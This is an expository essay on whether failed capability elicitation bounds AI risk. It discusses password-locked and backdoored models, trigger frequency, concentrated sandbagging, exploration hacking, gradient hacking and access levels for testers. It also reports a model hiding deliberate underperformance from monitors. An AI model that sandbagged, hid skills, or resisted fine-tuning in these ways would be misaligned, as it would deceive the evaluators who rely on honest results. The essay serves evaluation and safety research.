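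Even a perfect sample supports a claim only about the configuration tested, including the weights, prompts, tools and time limit. Suppose a password-locked model would solve 80% of the tasks with the password but fails all 60 without it. The 5% upper bound on its success rate is correct for use without the password, but it doesn't apply to use with the password, and neither would a bound from 6,000 failures. The same is true if someone has switched off five attention heads and can switch them on again.

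More testing helps if the unlocking condition sometimes appears in the test by chance. Suppose a trigger occurs in one in 10,000 test prompts but in half of the prompts after release. A random sample of 1,000 test prompts has a 90% chance of missing it. By Srivastava's rule, the tester would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Srivastava also proves a limit on how well anyone can estimate risk from such a sample. In the worst case, the average error is at least

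(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

where δ is the trigger's frequency after release and L is the difference it makes to the harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. With δ = 0.5, L = 1 and the other numbers above, the error is at least 0.11. Choosing each prompt in the light of earlier answers need not help much, because a model can behave exactly like a safe one until it encounters the trigger.

### What people can extract and what inputs can trigger

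Statistical evidence about the tested configuration doesn't extend to the others, so a safety claim needs a separate argument to cover them. Joshua Clymer gives one in the Redwood Research essay on when elicitation bounds risk. He distinguishes two purposes of elicitation.

*Human-bounding* elicitation estimates how much people could get out of a model by prompting, equipping or retraining it. A team of testers stands in for attackers, and the estimate is sound if the testers are at least as capable as the attackers. Clymer gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they represent.

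*Generalization-bounding* elicitation estimates what a model might do if something it encounters after release unlocks dangerous behaviour. Comparing the skills of testers and attackers doesn't help with this estimate. The developer needs a version of the model that behaves at least as dangerously in the test as the released model would in use.

Hidden capabilities can raise problems of both generalization, as when a trigger phrase appears in ordinary use, and extraction, as when an attacker restores five attention heads. Comparing the skill of evaluators and attackers is also misleading if the attacker has secret information. For example, a hundred skilled contractors may fail to find a password that an accomplice of the developer already knows.

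### Underperformance on a few strategic tasks

Clymer first considers developers who only prompt a helpful-only model and so have to argue that helpfulness training removed any tendency to underperform. This is plausible if the model has a general aversion to harmful tasks, because the aversion would also appear in helpfulness training that included some dangerous tasks. It is much less plausible if the model underperforms only on the few tasks that matter most to its plans.

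He calls this "concentrated" underperformance. It differs from dependence on few components, and either can occur without the other. A model might fail a single task because of changes throughout the network, or fail every subject because of a signal along one direction in the residual stream.

If a model hides a skill by underperforming on a few tasks, the low scores may look odd beside its results on similar tasks or the results of earlier models. If it underperforms on many tasks, the developer's ordinary efforts to improve the model will probably train the behaviour away. For instance, a model that puts an unusual number of bugs into important safety research would look suspicious, while many engineers would work to improve a model that is bad at all research.

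The dilemma is weaker when nobody knows what score to expect. Clymer's example is a model's ability to manipulate its own activations to fool a monitor. Frontier models also get uneven scores for reasons unrelated to hiding capabilities, so a suspicious score can be hard to recognise.

A dishonest developer can largely avoid the dilemma. They can install the lock after all other training, so that no later training removes it, and choose a locked score that fits the model's other results. Clymer also doubted that the models of the time could do targeted sandbagging. That doubt is much harder to hold now that GPT-6 Astra has hidden deliberate underperformance from OpenAI's monitors, even though it did so on instruction.

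### Three premises about fine-tuning

If developers can't rule out narrow underperformance, Clymer suggests that they fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself and test it on new examples. A low score then supports an upper bound if three premises hold:

1. *Coverage:* if the model would underperform on the test tasks, it would also underperform on the training tasks.
2. *Penalty:* the training signal makes underperformance costly, through a higher loss or a lower reward.
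3. *Removal:* where training penalises underperformance, it removes enough of it for the final score to be close to the model's real ability.

**Coverage** is safe if the developer has a very large number of examples and divides them at random between training and testing. But dangerous tasks are scarce. Clymer imagines ten, with five used for training and five for testing. If the model underperforms only on the task about colluding with other AIs, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set and the model is never trained on it.

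Developers may also separate the two sets on purpose, because training on very similar tasks could teach the model the skill. But the more the sets differ, the more likely developers are to miss a narrow lock. In one of the experiments with locked models, for example, training on reasoning puzzles did not remove a lock on hacking.

A failed elicitation attempt also proves less when the answers are long, because a model can often recognise text it wrote itself. During fine-tuning it continues somebody else's text, while during the test it continues its own. It could therefore imitate good work in training and still underperform in the test. Clymer describes a possible remedy, in which the training examples switch between the model's text and human text at irregular points, so that the model can't predict whose words come next.

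**Penalty** fails when people cannot demonstrate or recognise the model's best work. Testers can partly make up for this by taking more time, such as a week on an answer that a model produces in five minutes. But the best approach for a model may be one that people would not think of. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training such an agent to work like a person could make it perform worse.

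Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* explains that fine-tuning on good examples brings out performance up to the level of the examples or the level the model can imitate, whichever is lower. Suppose testers train a model on a grandmaster's chess moves. If it still plays worse than a grandmaster, it probably couldn't play at that level before training either, but if it plays as well as one, it may have been capable of far better play before.

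A model that cannot match expert virologists after training on plenty of their work probably lacks expert skill in virology, provided that coverage and removal also hold. This is about the most useful upper bound a failed attempt can give, but it applies only to the experts' way of working. The model might do better if it divided the problem up differently.

The **removal** premise can fail if there are too few demonstrations, which are expensive. It can also fail if the model underperforms only rarely, because this may add too little to the loss for training to correct it much, yet one dangerous success could cause harm. A model might also learn during a month of use in ways that training over shorter periods never exercises. The premise failed for some of the circuit-broken locks.

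Reinforcement learning has a further weakness, called exploration hacking. Suppose a model knows of an unpublished flaw in the Linux operating system, and testers reward it for breaking into Linux machines. If the model never uses the flaw in training, the testers have no success to reward. Redwood Research considers this easiest for a model that knows exactly which actions to avoid. A model that doesn't know which actions would work may take one by accident.

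Developers can check the premises by trying their methods on models with known locks. Clymer thinks a few varied tests would be reasonably strong evidence, because they would support a theory that already predicts success. But installed locks may not resemble natural ones, and the tests can only show recovery up to a level that somebody has already observed. The tests also don't yet provide an error rate, comparable to the 5% in the statistical example, for the premise that training removes underperformance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that it had too few models, and only one team of testers, to estimate how often its methods would detect a lock.

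### Can a model resist fine-tuning?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, is more confident in fine-tuning evaluations. A model can fail on purpose when testers only prompt it, and it can avoid successful actions when they use reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning supplies the correct answers, so the model can't withhold them. If the training and test examples come from the same source, Hubinger sees *gradient hacking* as the only serious way for a capable model to keep failing.

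A gradient-hacking model interferes with how training changes it. For example, it might commit to failing badly whenever it detects that its goal has changed. Small changes to the goal would then increase the loss, so training would avoid them. Hubinger expects gradient hacking to be very difficult, because the model would need to understand in detail how training affects its own thinking.

*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, a forum post about supervised fine-tuning, supports him with evidence from tamper resistance, the attempt to build models that fine-tuning cannot easily change. Researchers in that field control the whole training process, yet several hundred steps of fine-tuning undo TAR, one of their methods. A model trying to protect itself can influence training only through its own activations and outputs, so resisting fine-tuning should be harder for it than for the researchers.

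The argument is reasonable for a model of roughly human ability, which is the only kind the post covers. But the researchers' failure may only show that their methods are immature. Le and colleagues' circuit-broken lock is also a partial counterexample, because it shows that a model can keep a hidden skill through at least moderate fine-tuning. A developer can produce such a model even if a model can't make itself resistant to fine-tuning.

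In a different objection, Clymer worries less about gradient hacking than about "more boring failures", such as too few examples or demonstrations that don't suit the model. These failures seem more pressing for now, because they don't require strategic deception by the model and can affect an honest developer's evaluation. They can also be addressed by ordinary means, such as collecting more and better examples.

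### Four kinds of access

How much a failure proves also depends on what the testers could do to the model and on whether other people will have its weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access: black-box access, which mainly means prompting, grey-box access, which can include fine-tuning, and white-box access to everything inside the model.

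| Access | What a failure supports | What could still overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | The prompts and tools the testers tried do not bring out the skill | An untried prompt, a password or further training |
| Fine-tuning interface | Training on the testers' examples does not bring it out | A narrow lock the examples missed, or a lock that resists training |
| Full weights | Neither retraining nor the edits the testers tried bring it out | Parts stored elsewhere, or an untried method |
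| Weights that others will also hold | An attacker with similar data, money and methods would probably fail too | Better data, more money or later methods |

Black-box testers, who can only prompt the model, can never try every input. Che and colleagues point out that there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. These testers can learn more if the developer also gives them a helpful-only version of the model and versions from earlier in training.

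A *fine-tuning interface* lets testers try to remove a lock without seeing the weights. Charnock and colleagues specify that the fine-tuning should be unfiltered. This matters because an interface that rejects hazardous examples would block the training most likely to open a narrow lock. If fine-tuning fails to recover a capability, that is also some evidence that unknown prompts would fail, since fine-tuning usually recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack in Che and colleagues' experiments. They compare this to testing a building under heavier loads than it will have to bear. Engineers can calculate a building's safety margin, but testers can estimate a language model's margin only from experience with similar models.

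Testers who have the full weights can also edit activations, add noise, and look for the mechanism that suppresses a skill. Failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Mahran notes that a classifier reading the activations cannot prove that a distinction is absent if it treats the internal states that carry the distinction as the same. Barnett and Thiergart add that if a safety case relies on testers having access that attackers lack, it also relies on nobody stealing the weights.

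Once other people hold the weights, the testers lose that advantage. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that a developer should therefore test a reasonable range of modifications that attackers could make. In OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Their clear description of the attacker makes the result much easier to interpret.

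Wallace and colleagues also list reasons they may have underestimated gpt-oss. Their training dataset was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were simple, and they did not train the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. They estimated that gpt-oss could solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises given 367 attempts at each. Making that many attempts would probably expose someone attacking a live system, but not someone privately searching public code for flaws.

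Clymer doubts that any team can stand in for the whole research community over time. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat its tests as methods improve and restrict access if the results get worse. After releasing the weights, it can repeat the tests but can't take the model back. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore recommends thorough elicitation before the weights are released, and asks developers to publish their results as lower bounds, along with their methods.

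### Worst-case results

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) and later formal results on undetectable backdoors show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test catches every hidden behaviour in the worst case.

These results may not apply to models produced by ordinary training, because the proofs rely on an adversary who deliberately builds a cryptographic secret into the model. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from ARC, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, says ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise by accident. It adds that trained networks are already hard to understand and might hide a behaviour in a less exact way.

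ARC also notes that in the worst case, the tester has only the finished model. A tester who can observe the whole training process has more information, just as anyone with the secret key could easily identify the altered model in ARC's construction. But an auditor depends on the developer for that information, and the adversary in the proofs is a dishonest developer.
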